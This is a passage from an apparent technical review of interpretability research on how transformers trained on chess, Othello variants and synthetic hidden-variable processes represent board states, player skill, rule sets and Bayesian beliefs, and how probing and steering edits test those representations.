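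Davis and colleagues repeated the deletions on a large scale, and the share of probability on legal continuations of the modified game rose from 41.0% to 88.8%. As a control, they also added random vectors of the same length as their edits. The model's top choice stayed the same after 98.75% of these random edits but only 0.05% of the deletions, so an edit of this size is not harmful in itself. This control is fairly weak, though, because a random direction in a 768-dimensional space will barely overlap with the directions for pieces. A better control would be to delete some other pawn and count how often the model then moves a piece onto C2.

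An edit's success also depends on its strength. *Scaling Effects on Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models* (Davis and Sukthankar, 2025) reports that deletions succeed about 92% of the time at the right strength, but the range of strengths that work is narrow and shrinks as the game goes on. Davis and Sukthankar suspect that stronger edits overwrite other information about the board. Karvonen similarly found that about 98% of moves were legal when he searched for a suitable strength separately for each move. Because he chose strengths that gave legal moves, this figure is an upper limit and not a fair score, but it suggests that many of the remaining errors come from a crude edit rather than a poor internal board.

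The edit probably deletes the piece as far as legal moves are concerned, and makes the model's representation of some other pieces less clear. Whether the deletion goes further is unclear, because Karvonen scored only whether moves were legal. A white pawn on C2 also protects B3 and D3, so a model that had lost the pawn should be less likely to put pieces there.

In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) trained chess models on several datasets, including Karvonen's 16 million games, and concluded that the decoded board plays no causal role in most of the models. In one argument, they compare the direction at the last layer that would most reduce the board probe's error with the direction that would most reduce the model's error in predicting the next token. The two were almost perpendicular, which suggests that the probe and the prediction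 use different parts of that layer's activation vector.

This argument applies only to the last layer, where the model may have already finished using its board, as the Othello models apparently had. Karvonen's single-layer edits fit that explanation. Deleting a piece at the fifth layer of the 8-layer model resulted in 85.5% legal moves, compared with 42.5% at the last layer, which was hardly more than with no edit.

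### Changing the players' strength

To edit strength, Karvonen averaged the model's vectors over 2,000 games by strong players and 2,000 by weak ones, again between turns 25 and 35, and took the difference:

$$v=\bar h_{\text{strong}}-\bar h_{\text{weak}}.$$

Adding a multiple of this skill vector at every character should make the model continue the game as stronger players would, and subtracting it should make the model play as weaker players would. He had the model play 5,000 games in each condition against the chess program Stockfish at its weakest setting, which he puts at about 1300 Elo. In half the conditions, games began with 20 random moves. The table gives win rates, counting a draw as half a win.

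| Model and opening | No edit | Skill vector added | Skill vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, standard | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| 16 layers, 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |
| 8 layers, standard | 49.6% | 54.8% | 5.5% |
| 8 layers, 20 random moves | 15.7% | 31.3% | 3.6% |

Adding the vector helps only a little in games that begin from the standard opening. Karvonen attributes this to the average rating in the training data, 1,690, which is already higher than the model can play, so the model has little unused ability.

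Without an edit, random openings cut the larger model's win rate from 69.6% to 16.7%. The model may represent such unfamiliar positions poorly, but Karvonen proposes another explanation in a blog post on the same experiments, *Manipulating Chess-GPT's World Model*. Players who open with 20 random moves are probably not very good, so a model trained to predict the next character should assign more probability to bad moves, however well it represents the board. The model may therefore have the right $s_t$ in the formula for an ideal predictor and still play badly, because the opening is a document-type cue for weak players.

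Two results support this. The strength probe classified 99.4% of 4,000 games with random openings as games by weak players. But the probe could only output "weak" or "strong" and was trained only on real games, so its classifications of these unusual games are not very strong evidence. The skill edit is better evidence, since it raised the win rate from 16.7% to 43.2%. The edit adds the same vector in every game, so the vector cannot encode the position of the pieces in any particular game. The model must therefore already have been able to compute whatever information about the position it needed to play better.

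The vector restored only about half of the lost performance. Karvonen says he cannot tell whether the rest was not recovered because the model tracks unusual positions less well or because the edit is too crude. The original 69.6% may not be the right target, because 20 random moves can leave one side so far ahead that the result depends less on skill.

Balogh and Jelasity's experiments suggest that random openings also worsen tracking, at least when they are long. The researchers had a model trained on Karvonen's games play an opponent that moved at random. The model eventually made an illegal move in 10.7% of games that started with an opening from the training data, 24.4% after 20 random moves and 49.5% after 60. Imitating weak players can't explain this, since weak players' games on Lichess also contain only legal moves. However, when the opponent instead made the moves to which the model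 gave the highest probability, illegal moves were less common after 20 random moves than after ordinary openings (20.3% of games against 28.7%). The evidence for worse tracking is therefore mixed for openings of 20 random moves, the length Karvonen used, and both explanations could be partly right.

The increase in the win rate is more informative than the decrease, because random damage is unlikely to make a model win more than twice as many games. Subtracting the vector might make the model play worse simply by damaging it, especially as Karvonen's best negative edit to the larger model changed every layer except the first. Karvonen also chose edit strengths at which over 98% of moves were still legal, which rules out severe damage whether the vector was added or subtracted.

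### Does the board survive a change of strength?

The rate of legal moves is only an indirect check on the model's board tracking, because a model can misplace one piece and still play a legal move with another. Even a rate of 98% would be a clear decline from 99.8%. A direct check would be to run the board probes while the skill vector is active and test whether their output still matches the actual position. Karvonen did not report this check, or the reverse check of whether deleting a piece changes the estimated strength of the players.

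Adding the skill vector could also change the represented board position, because skill and position may be correlated. If strong players have castled more often by turn 30, for example, the vector could contain a little information about the player's king being on G1.

No later study seems to have made this measurement on Karvonen's model. In chess, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) came closest in *Playing Dumb*, a study of Maia-2, which predicts human moves for a given rating. They collected positions in which Maia-2 makes a serious mistake at low ratings but finds the best move at high ones. They trained probes for 172 facts about the board, such as whether a knight attacks two more valuable pieces. The probes' average accuracy stayed near 96% at every rating, while the share of best moves rose from 14.4% in the lowest group of ratings to 89.4% in the highest. Retraining only the output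 layer raised the lowest group's share to 82.8%, so even when imitating a weak player, the model still had most of what it needed to find the best move.

This is what a clean separation of state and document type would look like, but Maia-2's design makes that separation easy. The model receives both the board and the rating as inputs, whereas Karvonen's model has to infer them from the same moves. The rating also enters only through the attention mechanism, which the encoded board can bypass through the residual stream, so it would be surprising if changing the rating erased the board. Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, disabled attention heads one by one in the related Maia-3 and found that higher ratings make the moves depend more on deeper layers. In that model, at least, the rating affects how the network processes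 the position and not just which candidate move it picks at the end.

Baldwin ran a closer equivalent in Othello, with a model that had to infer the player type from the moves. In each training game, the player favoured one corner, choosing the legal move nearest that corner 80% of the time and a random legal move otherwise. Probes identified the player type with up to 99% accuracy. They also reached 93% on a model trained only on unbiased games, which contained no player types, so most of that accuracy could be obtained from disc positions alone.

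When Baldwin edited the player type, the decoded board was immediately and badly disrupted. Later layers gradually restored it, and in that example the model returned to its usual predictions. Repeated edits at several layers sometimes changed the model's favourite move, but he never managed to reverse its preference from one corner to the opposite one. In the one board edit he shows, flipping the disc on C2 left the model's preference for the top left corner in place. These are individual examples without an overall score, but they suggest that, when a model infers both variables from the same moves, editing the player type can disrupt the board even if editing the board doesn't affect the player type.

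## Which rules apply and where the pieces are: models trained on several Othello variants

The rules of a game affect both which move comes next and what that move does to the board, while a player's strength or preference for one corner affects only which legal move comes next. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato trained transformers on a mix of records from two games played on an Othello board under different rules. The records aren't labeled by game, so a model has to infer the rules from the moves. The rule set is therefore a document-type latent, and the arrangement of the discs is the tracked state.

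### Four games on one board

Chawla and colleagues define a game by its starting position $B_0$, a validation rule $V$ that gives the legal moves on any board, and an update rule $U$ that gives the board after a move. They call ordinary Othello "Classic" and add three variants.

| Game | Starting position | Legal moves | Effect on trapped discs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classic | Four discs in the centre | Squares that trap an opposing disc | All of them flip |
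| NoMidFlip | As in Classic | As in Classic | Only the two end discs of each trapped line flip |
| DelFlank | Discs spread out | Empty squares next to one of the player's own discs | All of them leave the board |
| Iago | As in Classic | As in Classic | As in Classic, but the words for the squares are scrambled |

Suppose Black has a disc on A4, White has discs on B4, C4 and D4, and Black plays E4. In Classic, all three white discs turn black. In NoMidFlip, B4 and D4 turn black but C4 stays white. A trapped line of one or two discs has no middle, so the two games produce identical boards until a player traps at least three discs in a line. The boards then differ, but the record of moves often remains legal in both games for some time.

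DelFlank differs from Classic in all three parts of the definition. Captures reopen squares, so a record can contain the same square twice. This never happens in Classic, so a repeated square is a document-type cue that is enough to identify the game. A move to one of the four central squares is also such a cue, because those squares are already full when a Classic game begins.

The models have the same size as Othello-GPT. A single-game model trained on 20 million records, and a mixed model on 40 million, half from each game. Some games offer many more legal moves than others, so Chawla and colleagues scored predictions on a common scale:

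$$\alpha = 1-\frac{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)}{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,U_0)}.$$

Here $P$ is the ideal distribution over next moves, $Q$ is the model's, and $U_0$ gives every move the same probability. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how poorly one distribution approximates another. A perfect model scores 1 and random guessing scores 0. The mixed models scored between 0.983 and 0.996, about 0.005 below the single-game models.

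### The ideal prediction when two games fit

Chawla and colleagues call a record ambiguous if it is legal in two games but leads to different boards and different legal moves. The moves and the rules together determine the board, so the only uncertainty is about the game. The double sum in the formula for an ideal predictor becomes a sum over games:

$$p(x_{t+1}\mid x_{1:t})=\sum_{g} p(g\mid x_{1:t})\,\frac{\mathbb{1}[x_{t+1}\in V_g]}{|V_g|}.$$

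$V_g$ is the set of legal moves on the board that game $g$ would have produced, and $|V_g|$ is the number of moves in it. The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the move is in that set and 0 otherwise.

Suppose two games, A and B, are equally likely. A has four legal moves and B has five, and three of these are legal in both. Each shared move gets a probability of 0.5/4 + 0.5/5 = 0.225. The move legal only in A gets 0.5/4 = 0.125, and each of the two moves legal only in B gets 0.5/5 = 0.1.

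An ideal edit of the rule set changes the probability of each game but leaves both lists of legal moves alone.

| Probability of game A | Each shared move | A's own move | Each of B's own moves | A's share of game-specific probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.225 | 0.125 | 0.1 | 0.385 |
| 0.9 | 0.245 | 0.225 | 0.02 | 0.849 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The last column gives the fraction of probability that goes to A's move, counting only moves that are legal in one game and not the other. The edit barely changes the probabilities of the shared moves, so an experimenter has to look at the game-specific ones. A board edit has a different effect, because flipping a disc changes which moves are on the lists.

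The probability of each game comes from the moves already played:

$$p(g\mid x_{1:t})\;\propto\; p(g)\prod_{k=0}^{t-1}\frac{1}{|V_g(x_{1:k})|}.$$

This holds if every move was legal in $g$; otherwise the probability is zero. When the player makes a move that both games allow, the game that allowed fewer moves becomes more probable. In the worked case, a shared move raises the probability of A from 1/2 to 5/9, and a move legal only in A raises it to 1.

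A model can have a high $\alpha$ score even if it gets these probabilities wrong. In the worked case, a model that gave A probability 0.7 instead of 0.5 would still score about 0.987. Chawla and colleagues therefore trained linear probes to read the probability of each game from the vectors of the Classic–NoMidFlip model. At layers 1 to 4, the probes did no better than a probe given only the moves and their places in the record. At layers 5 to 8, the probes' estimates were about 90% accurate. After a move that only Classic allows, the decoded probability of NoMidFlip fell most reliably at layers 5 and 6, though less reliably in longer games.

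Even a model trained on only one game may carry a signal of whether a move is legal. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) found in *From States to Dynamics* that linear probes on Othello-GPT can distinguish legal from illegal moves. The probes can also distinguish between moves to an occupied square, moves that trap nothing and moves out of turn, although the training data contained no illegal moves. A model trained on two games could use such a signal to identify the game, since a move that breaks one game's rules must come from the other.

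### Board probes that work across games

For each game, Chawla and colleagues trained linear probes to classify every square as "mine", "yours" or "empty", which gives 192 directions at each layer. They then compared the directions for the same square and label in two games using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The similarity was about 0.95 in the early and late layers of the Classic–NoMidFlip model and about 0.67 in the Classic–DelFlank model.

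To test whether the model uses these directions the same way in both games, they edited one game's board with the other game's probes. As in the single-game experiments, they added a probe direction to flip or erase a disc, this time at all eight layers, and counted errors in the predicted moves. In both pairs of games, the other game's probes worked almost as well as the matching ones, so the model does not keep an unrelated board for each game.

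This result is expected for NoMidFlip, since the borrowed direction is nearly the same vector as the matching one. The DelFlank result is more surprising, but a vector with a similarity of 0.67 still has two thirds of its length along the matching direction. Chawla and colleagues used one fixed strength that they had not fully tuned, and an edit that was stronger than necessary could lose a third of its strength and still work. The model's boards for the two games overlap enough that editing one affects the other, which is a weaker claim than saying the model has a single board.

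The averages also obscure differences between squares. For each square, Chawla and colleagues calculated how often Classic and NoMidFlip would give it different values on an ambiguous record. The two games' directions were further apart for squares that differed more often. This disagreement rate accounted for 35% of the variation in similarity at layer 5, 73% at layer 6 and 95% at layer 8. The directions for "empty" were almost identical everywhere, because a filled square stays filled in both games. The model therefore seems to share its representation of the board between the games except where they conflict.

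Part of this could come from the probes. Two probes trained on different games may pick up different correlations between neighbouring squares, even if the model represents the squares in the same way. A stricter test would use probes trained on the other game to edit only the squares whose contents differ between the two games, on move records that are legal in both.

### The same game with scrambled names

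Iago has the same rules as Classic, so any difference in how a model represents their boards must come from the words. In the Classic–Iago model, the similarity between the two sets of probe directions was about 0.03, no higher than for random probes. The raw direction for "C4 is mine" in one game is therefore unrelated to the raw direction for the same fact in the other.

Chawla and colleagues then looked for the rotation of the 512-dimensional space that best aligned the two sets of directions. After this alignment, the similarity was 0.98. The baseline for comparison is 0.68, which random probes reached after alignment, because a rotation has a lot of freedom when there are only 192 directions to match. Since rotations preserve angles, the high similarity means that the directions for any two squares are at nearly the same angle to each other in both games.

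The match also appears in the model's output. Chawla and colleagues fitted one rotation to the model's vectors at all layers and positions. They then gave the model Classic records, applied the rotation at a single layer, and scored the output against the corresponding Iago moves. Without the rotation, the score $\alpha$ was about −2.9, much worse than guessing, because the model was confident about the wrong squares. Applying the rotation at any one of the first seven layers brought the score close to the model's usual score on Iago.

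At the eighth layer, the rotation worked well only at the start of a game. Chawla and colleagues suggest that a rotation so close to the output can only rename the predicted moves, but the task requires only that. They also say the rotation may fit the last layer poorly because it was fitted to all the layers together, which seems the more likely explanation.

Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that these results don't show that the model uses one board for both games. Two models trained separately, one on Classic and one on Iago, might pass the same test because they would have solved the same problem under different names. In *mOthello* (2024), Hua, Yun and Pavlick trained models on Othello records in several artificial languages and found that ordinary training did not produce a common space for all the languages. Adding anchor tokens, which are words the languages share, helped to produce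 one. The Iago result is compatible with this finding and adds that two separate boards can have the same shape.

### Changing the rules while the decoded board stays the same

To edit the rule set, Chawla and colleagues used the probes for game identity. They took the difference between the two games' directions,

$$v=\mu_{\text{NoMidFlip}}-\mu_{\text{Classic}},$$

and added a multiple of it to the residual stream on records that were legal in both games. At layers 1 to 4 this changed the predicted moves little or not at all, and at layers 6 to 8 the effect was also small. At layer 5 it clearly shifted the predictions towards moves that are legal in NoMidFlip. The NoMidFlip board that the probes decoded from later layers hardly changed, even on the squares where the two games disagree.

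The edit seems to change the tracked state as well as the document type, so it doesn't give the clean separation that the chess experiments never quite achieved either. Classic and NoMidFlip have the same validation rule, so they allow the same moves on the same board. Suppose C3 is empty and C5 is white in the earlier example. White can play C3 in Classic because the move traps the black piece on C4. In NoMidFlip, C4 is white, so C3 is illegal unless it traps a black piece along another line. If the edit had left the model using the Classic board and only changed how future captures work, the prediction for C3 should have stayed the same.

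The later layers must therefore have begun to rely on a different board, at least in part. Most likely, the model's vectors already carried both values of C4, and the edit changed how much weight each received. An ideal predictor would do the same, keeping both lists of legal moves and changing only the probability of each game. On this reading, the edit should leave the decoded board unchanged. It would change which rules count as having applied since the first move, and therefore which of the two boards the later layers rely on.

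Similar edits at other layers had little effect, so the shift at layer 5 is unlikely to be a general effect of disturbing the network. Chawla and colleagues conclude that a small part of the network, which they can locate and steer, determines which game's rules the model follows when the rules conflict.

### Changing the rules when the model has only one board

The same kind of edit has a different effect in the Classic–DelFlank model. DelFlank's rules are so permissive that very few of its games stay legal in Classic for long. Of 20 million random DelFlank records, Chawla and colleagues expect about 19,500 to be legal in Classic up to move 5, about 19 up to move 10, and at most one beyond move 12. An ideal predictor should therefore treat any longer record that is legal in both variants as Classic.

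When a record fits both games, the model seems to treat it as Classic. On these records, the Classic probes at layer 5 read about 99% of the squares correctly, while the DelFlank probes read only 67.1% correctly. Training gave the model almost no incentive to compute the DelFlank board.

Steering towards DelFlank strongly affected the predicted moves in the first few layers but had essentially no effect at layer 5. Steering in these early layers achieved about 75% of the possible improvement towards DelFlank's legal moves early in a game, falling to about 30% by move 30. It also changed the decoded board. Steering at layer 1 raised the accuracy of the DelFlank probes at layer 5 from 67.1% to 77.4%, and steering at layer 2 raised it to 75.8%.

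These results make sense if the model computes only one board. By layer 5 that board is Classic's, so an edit there has no DelFlank board to select. An earlier edit can still affect how the next layers compute the board. Baldwin saw something similar when he edited whose turn it was in an Othello model with a single set of rules. After an edit at layer 1, the decoded board stayed the same at first, and the middle layers then rebuilt it to suit the other player. The new board contained some mistakes, and in his example the model gave two illegal moves as much probability as the legal ones.

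The evidence that steering produces a DelFlank board has two weaknesses. An accuracy of 77.4% is only about a third of the way from 67.1% to the 99% that Classic probes reach. DelFlank's captures also remove discs, so its boards should be emptier on average. If the steering vector makes the probes classify more squares as empty, their accuracy could rise without the model tracking which discs were removed. Scoring only the squares where a capture removed a disc would help to rule this out.

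The change in moves also doesn't show whether the model tracks a different board for DelFlank, because DelFlank has its own validation rule. A model could keep the Classic board, apply DelFlank's rule to it, and so favour empty squares next to the player's own discs. That explanation doesn't work for NoMidFlip, where the legal moves can differ from Classic's only if the board differs.

### When the document type determines the state

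Judged by the probes, the rule set and the board separate cleanly in the Classic–NoMidFlip model but not in the Classic–DelFlank model. In both, however, the board depends on the rules. If $B_d(x_{1:t})$ is the board that the moves produce under rule set $d$, the joint belief is

$$p(d,s_t\mid x_{1:t})=\begin{cases}p(d\mid x_{1:t}) & \text{if } s_t=B_d(x_{1:t}),\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

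In chess, an experimenter can ask a model for stronger play without changing the position. In Othello, changing the rules for a whole game usually changes the board too, so there may be no edit that changes the document type but leaves the true state alone.

Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, show that a model can store hidden variables in separate, perpendicular parts of the residual stream without losing information only when the variables are independent given the text so far. This condition fails when a record fits two games that give C4 different colours. Separate stores could hold "50% Classic" and "50% black on C4", but not that C4 is black if the game is Classic. If the next move is legal only in Classic, a model with separate stores would have no way to infer that C4 is black. Separate stores lose nothing when the record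 fits only one game or when both games give the same board.

Transformers may tend to form separate stores even when these lose information. Shai and colleagues trained small transformers on sequences generated by five hidden processes. When the processes were independent, the models' vectors varied in about 10 dimensions, although a joint representation would need 242. When the processes were entangled, the models still started with separate stores and added dimensions only later in training. The Classic–NoMidFlip model, whose board is mostly shared but deviates at disputed squares, may be a compromise of this kind. This is a guess, because Chawla and colleagues did not follow their models through training.

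### How far the results extend

The rules also affect whether a board can be edited. Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026), in *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, trained one model on ordinary Othello and one on each of three simpler versions, then flipped one disc after 20 moves. Their edit index runs from −1, when the predictions still match the original board, to 1, when they match the edited board. Probe skill is 1 for perfect decoding and 0 for always guessing a square's most common value.

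| Rules | Skill of linear probes | Edit index with linear probes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Othello | 0.975 | 0.82 |
| Play next to one's own disc, trapped discs flip | 0.947 | 0.35 |
| Play next to one's own disc, no flips | 0.988 | −0.23 |
| Ordinary legal moves, no flips | 1.000 | −0.95 |

In the last version, each square always ends up with the same colour, whatever the order of play. The probes decode the board perfectly, but the model never needs to represent a disc's colour separately from its square, and the edit fails completely. *MetaOthello* pairs Classic with games in which captures keep changing the board. If one of the games had no captures, the model might have no editable board for that game, and probes trained on Classic might fail on it.

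The result in the second row seems inconsistent with the successful DelFlank edits, since DelFlank has the same rule for legal moves. Brodjian and colleagues applied their linear edit at one layer, whereas Chawla and colleagues steered all eight. That may not fully explain the difference, because another method Brodjian and colleagues tried, which edits every layer from a chosen starting point, did even worse on that version. DelFlank removes trapped discs instead of flipping them, and erasing a disc may be an easier edit than flipping one, as it was in Othello-GPT.

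Chawla and colleagues tested only one architecture and trained each model once, all with the same random seed, so the special role of layer 5 could be specific to those training runs. Brodjian and colleagues retrained their models with other seeds and found that the scores of successful board edits varied little. This is encouraging, but each of those models had only one set of rules and no game identity to edit.

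Every mixed model also trained on equal numbers of records from two games. The DelFlank results suggest that this balance matters, because the model had no accurate second board for records that the second game almost never produces. If NoMidFlip made up one in a thousand records instead of half of them, ambiguous records would nearly always come from Classic. The model might then compute only the Classic board, and steering at layer 5 might stop working for NoMidFlip as well.

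## Hidden variables with known dynamics, planted in text and edited one at a time

Researchers can invent hidden variables that can change separately, unlike the rules and board of an Othello game. They decide how a variable changes and how it affects the text, then generate training data accordingly. Because they know the whole process, they can calculate what an ideal reader should believe after every token and how a change in that belief should affect the next prediction.

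Suppose the variable moves from value $i$ to value $j$ between tokens with probability $T_{ij}$. Let $b_t(j)$ be the probability that an ideal reader gives to value $j$ after $t$ tokens. Then

$$b_t(j)\;\propto\;\sum_i b_{t-1}(i)\,T_{ij}\;p(x_t\mid j,\,x_{1:t-1}).$$

The reader first adjusts the probability of each value for a possible switch, multiplies it by the probability of the observed token under that value, and then rescales the results so they add up to 1.

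A document-type latent is the case in which the variable never switches. Every $T_{jj}$ is 1, so only one term of the sum remains:

$$b_t(j)\;\propto\;b_{t-1}(j)\;p(x_t\mid j,\,x_{1:t-1}).$$

The mixed Othello models needed this rule to work out which game they were reading.

Reversing a belief can take far more contrary evidence when the variable is fixed than when it can switch. Suppose a variable has two values, A and B, and a 0.95 chance of staying the same from one token to the next. The reader's belief can be measured by its log-odds, $\ln(b(A)/b(B))$, to which each token adds its own evidence. Because the variable may have switched since the last token, the probability of A before each new token is at most 0.95, however certain the reader was. The log-odds at that point therefore cannot exceed $\ln 19$, about 2.94, and six tokens that each favour B by 0.5 are always enough to reverse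 the belief. If the variable cannot switch, evidence accumulates without limit. Starting from even odds, a hundred tokens that each favour A by 0.5 produce log-odds of 50, and it takes about a hundred equally strong tokens favouring B to cancel them.

| Tokens read | Log-odds if the variable never switches | Log-odds if it stays with probability 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 for A | 50 | 2.52 |
| 100 for A, then 1 for B | 49.5 | 1.52 |
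| 100 for A, then 2 for B | 49 | 0.82 |
| 100 for A, then 3 for B | 48.5 | 0.23 |
| 100 for A, then 4 for B | 48 | −0.30 |

Four contrary tokens are enough in this example because, before each one, the possibility of a switch also moves the belief towards even odds. Similarly, a few gloomy sentences should change a reader's view of a story's current mood but hardly affect their belief that it is a detective story.

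Frequent switching also makes old tokens nearly useless for inferring the hidden variable's current value. In the two-value example, a token's effect on the log-odds shrinks by at least a tenth with every later token, so at most 12% of it is left after 20 tokens. A model that looked only at the last few dozen tokens would therefore predict almost as well as the ideal reader. In *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained a small single-layer transformer that works roughly this way, using sequences from a hidden variable with three values. Its attention fell mostly on a few recent tokens, and its output weights almost exactly matched those of the best linear predictor from the last eight tokens. Good predictions on switching data are therefore weak evidence that a model carries a belief forward from token to token.

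### Beliefs as points in a triangle

A belief about a variable with three values consists of three probabilities that add up to 1, so it can be drawn as a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty about one value. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, looked for this triangle inside a transformer trained on Mess3, a process whose hidden variable keeps its value 90% of the time and produces the matching token 85% of the time. Each token moves all possible beliefs into a smaller part of the triangle, and repeating this many times produces a fractal.

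The researchers fitted a linear map from the model's 64-number vectors to the ideal beliefs, and the mapped vectors reproduced the fractal. When they shuffled the beliefs among the vectors and refitted the map, it sent every vector to the centre of the triangle, so the fractal did not come from the fitting procedure.

The beliefs decoded from the model trained on Mess3 might still have reflected only its next-token predictions, since similar beliefs in Mess3 lead to similar predictions. Shai, Marzen and colleagues separated beliefs from predictions with a process that produces two random bits and then a third, which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. An ideal reader of this process has 36 distinct beliefs, many of which give the same prediction for the next bit. Distances between the decoded beliefs matched distances between the ideal beliefs with an $R^2$ (the share of variation accounted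 for) of 0.95, compared with 0.31 for distances between next-token predictions. The model's activations therefore held distinctions that were not needed to predict the next token, although the map could recover them only from all the layers together.

Ordinary training does not ensure this. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) point out in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* that a transformer can predict the next token well without summarising everything useful for predicting the rest of the text, because it can use attention to look up earlier tokens instead.

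### A hidden variable in ordinary-looking text

Mess3 produces strings built from three letters, which look little like prose. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) made the test more like real language by having an existing model, Gemma-2-2B, write the training data. Jerpelea chose eight directions from a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits a model's vectors into thousands of directions, many of which correspond to recognisable features. The eight were nearly perpendicular and did not tend to occur together in natural text.

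Jerpelea steered this teacher model along one of the eight directions at each token it wrote. The directions formed a ring. At each step, the current direction had a 0.95 chance of staying active and a 0.025 chance of switching to each of its two neighbours, so each direction lasted about 20 tokens on average. The resulting 400,000 documents of 256 tokens look like ordinary, if slightly odd, text. One describes a game that "will keep a relaxing feeling with a definite imperative aim".

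Steering would normally also alter the vectors that the teacher stores for earlier tokens. Jerpelea recomputed those vectors without steering at every step, so each new token depended only on the visible text and the current direction. The last factor in the update formula is then the teacher's probability for a token when steered along direction $j$, so the ideal belief can be calculated exactly.

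A student model with 110 million parameters learned from the text alone. At the best layer, a linear probe recovered the ideal beliefs from the student's vectors with an $R^2$ of 0.49. The direction with the highest decoded probability was the active one 57.7% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. The ideal reader reached 76.2%, but it used the teacher's exact probabilities, which the student did not have.

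Most of this performance does not require knowledge of the ring. A control student learned from text with the same eight directions and the same chance of staying, but where a switch was equally likely to lead to any of the other seven directions. On the ring documents, its $R^2$ was 0.41 and its accuracy about 52%. Jerpelea attributes the 0.08 difference in $R^2$ to the first student's knowledge of which switches are possible.

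To check this, Jerpelea scored both students on each document's "first dwell", the tokens before the first switch. Knowing the ring should not help there, because there is no earlier direction from which to predict the current one, and the two students did equally well. This is the study's best evidence that the student uses the transition probabilities $T_{ij}$ rather than only recognising each direction from the latest words. However, each set of documents had only one student, so it is unclear how much such scores vary between training runs.

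The first dwell also showed that an apparent ring in the student's vectors was at least partly memory of the previous direction. Jerpelea averaged the vectors over all the tokens written under each direction, then plotted the eight averages along the two axes on which they differed most. The averages formed a circle in the exact order of the ring. If the vectors keep some trace of the previous direction just after a switch, that alone would produce a circle, because each direction always follows one of its neighbours. The average for number 3, for example, would contain a little of numbers 2 and 4. When Jerpelea averaged only first-dwell tokens, the circle disappeared from the plot.

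A weaker ring remained on other axes. A circular pattern in the true order accounted for 38% of the variation among the first-dwell averages, more than any of the other 2,519 possible orders, and the control students showed no such preference. The effect is modest, because a typical order would account for about 29%, given that a circle takes up two of the seven dimensions in which eight averages can differ. It may also be weak evidence of how the student arranges the directions themselves. A reader who knows that the directions form a ring always allows for an unnoticed switch, so even during the first dwell it gives the current direction's neighbours more probability than the opposite directions, and averages of such beliefs would also form a ring.

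### Decoding a belief that the model does not use

Jerpelea describes the evidence for the ring as correlational. The evidence for the decoded beliefs is also correlational in both studies, since neither edited them. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, showed how much this matters by steering the original Mess3 network.

They compared an ordinary least-squares probe, the kind used in 2024, with a ridge probe, which penalizes large weights. As a reference, they also trained a set of directions directly on the results of edits, without regard to decoding. The table gives mean squared errors, first for decoding the belief and then for the model's predictions after an edit, measured against the predictions Bayes' rule requires.

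| Method | Decoding error | Prediction error after steering |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary probe | 0.000095 | 0.214 |
| Ridge probe | 0.0040 | 0.0020 |
| Directions trained on edits | 0.0032 | 0.0019 |

The ordinary probe decoded the belief about 40 times more accurately than the ridge probe, but steering with it had almost no effect on the predictions.

The reason is in how a probe sets its weights. Along each principal axis of the vectors, the weight is

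$$w=\frac{\mathrm{cov}}{\sigma^2+\lambda/n},$$

where $\mathrm{cov}$ is the covariance with the belief, $\sigma^2$ is the variance along that axis, $n$ is the number of examples and $\lambda$ is the penalty, which is zero for the ordinary probe. Suppose one axis has a variance of 5 and a covariance of 1, and another has a variance of $10^{-8}$ and a covariance of $10^{-6}$. The ordinary probe gives them weights of 0.2 and 100. With $\lambda/n=0.1$, the second weight falls to 0.00001 while the first barely changes. In the Mess3 network, a single axis with almost no variance held 91.5% of the ordinary probe's squared weight. A tiny push along this axis is enough to change the probe's reading, and the model's output hardly responds to it.

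Testing on new data does not expose the problem. On held-out sequences, the ordinary probe still decoded about ten times more accurately than the ridge probe. Jerpelea reduced the risk by using ridge regression. But Emneby and colleagues chose the size of their penalty by testing edits, and without edits there is no way to tell whether a given penalty is right.

As with the Othello board, a belief that the model uses may have no effect at some of the layers where it can be decoded. In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs* (2026), injected beliefs changed a language model's recommendations, while a random vector had little effect. In the upper layers, steering the belief no longer changed the recommendations, although the belief could still be decoded. Dai and colleagues found something similar in the early layers of pretrained models, which contained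 information that later computation bypassed.

### Editing the belief about one of two agents

In *Beliefs in Feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on text with two hidden variables and edited the models' belief about one variable at a time. The text records an exchange between two simple agents, and the hidden variables are their states. The symbol one agent produces becomes the other's input and affects what the other does next. Each token is a pair of symbols, one from each agent. In the main experiment, one agent is a version of Mess3 with three hidden states and the other has two.

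Although the agents influence each other, an ideal reader can keep separate beliefs about them. All the influence passes through the symbols, and the text contains every symbol. Once the reader knows what the first agent received, the second agent's hidden state provides no further information about the first's. If $r$ and $s$ are the two hidden states and the reader's initial beliefs about them are independent, they stay independent:

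$$p(r,s\mid x_{1:t})=p(r\mid x_{1:t})\;p(s\mid x_{1:t}).$$

(The full $s$ also includes the second agent's latest symbol.) A model can therefore store the two beliefs separately without losing information, which it cannot do with beliefs about the rules and board when an Othello record is ambiguous.

The two beliefs are independent only when both agents' symbols are visible. In another experiment, Ehrlich and colleagues hid one agent's symbols, which makes the beliefs depend on each other. The ideal beliefs then varied in about 22 dimensions instead of 8. In all ten comparisons, the trained models also needed more dimensions when they had less information.

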